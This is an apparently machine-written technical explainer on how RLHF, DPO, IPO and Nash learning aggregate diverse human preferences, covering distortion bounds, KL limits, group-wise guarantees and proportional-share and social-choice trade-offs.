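Noisy choices make average utility easier to estimate. When β is small, the probability that a user picks one response over another rises almost linearly with the difference in utility, so pooled win rates closely track differences in average utility. When β is large, each user almost always picks the response they prefer, however small the difference, so the choices no longer show how strong the preferences are.

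### Why the bounds hold

To see why no method can do better, suppose 20% of users value A at 1 and B at 0, while 80% value B at 0.1 and A at 0. At β = 5, the minority's stronger preference offsets its smaller size, and A wins 50.07% of comparisons. A slight change in the group sizes would make the split exactly even. But A's average utility is 2.5 times B's (0.20 versus 0.08).

If we add many more responses that users value exactly as they value B, every comparison is equally likely to go either way. A method can then find A only by guessing, and with enough responses it will almost never guess right. Weakening the majority's preference further, while adjusting the group sizes to keep the split even, raises the ratio to 2.53.

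The guarantee for Nash learning comes from an inequality between win rates and average utilities. Let U(y) be the average utility of y. Then

p(y ≻ y') − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) U(y) − (σ(β) − 1/2) U(y').

The first coefficient, β/4, is the steepest slope of the choice curve, which occurs where the two utilities are equal. The second is the curve's average slope as the utility difference goes from 0 to 1. If a user prefers y, the win rate exceeds one half by at most the steepest slope times the utility difference. If the user prefers y', the win rate falls below one half by at least the average slope times the difference. Because utilities are never negative, the inequality holds in both cases, and it still holds after averaging over users.

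The same inequality holds for policies. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every rival, including the policy with the highest average utility, π°. The left side is therefore at least zero, and rearranging gives

U(π°) / U(π_Nash) ≤ (β/4) / (σ(β) − 1/2).

At β = 5, this is 1.25/0.493 = 2.53, the same as the lower bound.

The argument gives a weaker bound for RLHF and DPO because the Borda winner may lose to the best response in a direct comparison. Gölz and colleagues therefore have to compare both responses with the average opponent. Doing so uses the inequality twice, so the upper bound is 2.53² = 6.42.

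### What a KL limit changes

A KL limit can make RLHF and DPO much worse. Suppose 6% of users value B at 1 and the other responses at 0, while 94% value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0. The reference policy produces A and B about equally often and almost never produces C, so a policy that must stay near it can effectively produce only A or B.

At β = 5, A beats B 69% of the time, but B beats C slightly more often than A does (6.6% of the time, compared with 4.7%). If 95% of the compared responses are C, this difference decides the ranking, and RLHF chooses B. A's average utility is 0.19 and B's is 0.06, a ratio of about 3. A similar population at β = 10 gives a ratio of about 220, and the ratio grows exponentially with β. Nash learning compares A with B directly and chooses A. Its distortion bound stays at D for every reference policy and every KL limit.

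If the data include some pairs far more often than independent draws would, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound, even at a fixed β. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena deliberately collects extra comparisons for new and highly ranked models, so its BTL rankings could have the same problem.

The exponential example requires a large mismatch between μ and the reference policy. Developers often collect comparisons between responses from the starting model, which makes the two similar, so the example doesn't show that ordinary RLHF fails this badly. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when μ and the reference policy are identical. The only known lower bound for that case is the one without a KL limit.

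### Where IPO fits

IPO maximises the average win rate directly, so without a KL limit it chooses the Borda winner, as Gölz and colleagues note. The bounds in the table therefore apply to IPO too in that case. Gölz and colleagues prove no results for IPO with a KL limit and list the distortion of other methods as an open question.

Their example suggests that IPO has the same weakness. B has a higher average win rate than A, so a version of IPO that could move a fixed distance from the reference policy would also choose B. With the usual penalty, IPO would move much less, and at τ = 0.1 the difference in average win rate makes B only about 1.1 times as likely as A. This is an inference from one example, and no one has proved an upper bound for IPO in this setting.

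*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) groups IPO with the methods that assume a single reward, although IPO drops the BTL formula.

### How far the guarantee reaches

Distortion describes the worst-case population, and methods may perform much better on real ones. Gölz and colleagues suggest a realistic β of about 4.6, at which a user picks the worst possible response over the best 1% of the time. Nash learning's distortion bound is then 2.34. A policy within that bound could still deliver less than half the achievable average utility, but the bound is a worst-case guarantee and does not predict typical performance.

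The proof treats each prompt separately, so it does not account for errors from generalising across prompts. It also assumes that training finds the exact equilibrium, though the earlier experiments with Nash-MD suggest that real training can stop well short of its target. The bound still holds with the usual KL penalty, but only in comparison with policies no further from the reference policy, as the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains. A policy that has barely moved from the reference may therefore satisfy the bound while giving users little benefit.

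Average utility also requires a common utility scale and the same β for all users. If one group uses a wider range of the scale, its preferences count for more.

Even if each user makes several comparisons, the lower bound still applies to RLHF, Nash learning and any other method that rarely picks a response that loses to every other response. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) proves that, for any fixed number of repeated comparisons per user, two different populations can produce identical data.

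Data on how long each person takes to choose could help, because people tend to decide faster when they care more. Echenique and colleagues model a decision as a process in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold, and prove that choices and response times together are enough to estimate the average preference, even with one choice per person. In tests on simulated data and on human choices between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones, their estimates kept improving with more data, while estimates from choices alone levelled off at the wrong value. The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold, and standard preference datasets don't record response times.

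### Guarantees for separate groups

A high average can hide a bad result for many people. In the opening example, A has the highest average utility but is worthless to 75% of users. Nash learning has the same problem, since its policy must be preferred to any other policy at least half the time on average over the whole population, but can lose badly within a group.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) address this by letting the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to. If a developer could identify the three groups in the example, giving each its favourite response would raise the average utility from 0.21 to 0.325.

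With separate groups, a developer could solve one Nash problem for each. Overlapping groups are harder, because someone who is both a beginner and a doctor still receives only one policy. Treating every combination as a new group would split the data too finely, since ten groups can have up to 1,024 combinations. The GLHF algorithm keeps a separate policy for each group, combines those that apply to the current user, and then updates them from that user's single comparison.

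The combined policy approximately satisfies the Nash condition within every group, so the inequality above applies to each group's averages. Every group therefore gets the same distortion bound D relative to its own best fixed policy, apart from an error that shrinks with more data. The data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the bound can't improve on D.

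Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and used held-out ratings to measure utility. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.08 under GLHF. These ratios are far below the theoretical worst case, though choosing among four coffees is a much simpler problem than generating open-ended text. GLHF also requires the developer to name the groups in advance and identify each user's groups when the model answers.

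### Proportional shares

If everyone must receive the same policy, another option is to give each response a probability close to the share of people who like it best. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, show that neither RLHF nor Nash learning does this. Without a KL penalty, both methods always produce A if 51% of raters prefer A to B. If two in every hundred raters then switch from A to B, both methods always produce B. The Nash equilibrium changes smoothly with the group sizes in the three-group example of Munos and colleagues, but with only two responses it can change as abruptly as a policy trained on a reward model.

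Exact proportionality is impossible with pairwise data. Suppose half the raters in one population rank the responses ABC and half rank them CBA, so nobody's favourite is B. In a second population, half rank them BAC and half rank them CAB, so nobody's favourite is A. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, so no method that uses only the pairwise win rates can distinguish them.

The win rates do limit the share of raters who can rank each response first. If a response wins only 45% of comparisons with another response, at most 45% of raters can rank it first. Kim and colleagues make each response's probability proportional to its lowest win rate against any other response. In the 55-55-95 example, the lowest rates for A, B and C are 55%, 45% and 5%, which give probabilities of 52%, 43% and 5%.

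They tested this on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF and Nash learning won 77.8% and 77.1% of comparisons with a randomly chosen film, but both gave zero probability to at least one film that some people ranked first. The proportional method won 59.9%, but gave every film at least 49% of its proportional share on average over repeated runs. Nash learning was harder to manipulate than RLHF. A group that misreported its preferences could raise its favourite film's probability by an average of 1.2 percentage points under Nash learning and 6.1 under RLHF.

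The benefit was less consistent for a language model with 3 billion parameters. On a test of style preferences, the proportional method gave every group at least 50% of its share, compared with 38% for DPO, and its win rate fell by less than one point. On a test of preferences about level of expertise, the proportional method gave every group at least 14% of its share, compared with 13% for DPO. GPT-4.1 classified the responses into groups, so errors in its labels may have hidden part of the effect.

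### Requirements that conflict

Proportionality conflicts with the main attraction of Nash learning, which is that it picks the Condorcet winner. A method that always does so must choose A every time in the 51% case, leaving the other 49% of raters with nothing. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can always choose the Condorcet winner and also guarantee each group a positive fraction of its share. Even without the Condorcet requirement, a method that uses only pairwise preferences among M responses can't guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share, or 10% of its share when there are 20 responses.

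Nash learning has a stronger majority property than choosing the Condorcet winner. Its equilibrium produces only responses in the *Smith set*, the smallest set in which every member beats every response outside it. If A, B and C form a cycle and all three beat D, the equilibrium never produces D. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, find that many other payoffs keep this property, including the log-odds of winning. The payoff must treat the two players symmetrically and give every losing probability a lower value than an even contest. A preference model can therefore misjudge the size of majorities and still keep the equilibrium within the Smith set, provided it gets their direction right and gives consistent answers when the responses swap places.

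The equilibrium fails a different requirement, *monotonicity*, which says that a response should never become less likely because more people prefer it. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, so the equilibrium gives each a probability of one third. If A's win rate against B rises to 70%, A's probability falls to 25% and C's rises to 50%. The equilibrium produces B less often because B is now weaker, and this favours C because B is the response that beats it. The Borda rule always satisfies monotonicity.

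Shi and colleagues also prove that changing the payoff can't always make the equilibrium match a chosen spread of responses. If preferences fit BTL scores r(y), one natural target gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(y)), so a 73% preference between two responses produces a 73-27 split. No smooth payoff based only on pairwise preferences makes this target the unique equilibrium for every set of scores.

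That theorem covers games without a KL penalty. With a uniform reference policy, τ = 1 and log-odds as the payoff, the penalised equilibrium is exactly this target whenever the BTL assumption holds. But with the penalty, the equilibrium no longer always chooses the Condorcet winner, as the 55-55-95 example showed.

Some other properties still hold with the penalty. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) cites results by Korkmaz showing that the KL-penalised equilibrium limits what raters can gain by misreporting their preferences and keeps the consistency between merged populations that helps to single out maximal lotteries. These results don't hold for every alternative to KL divergence.
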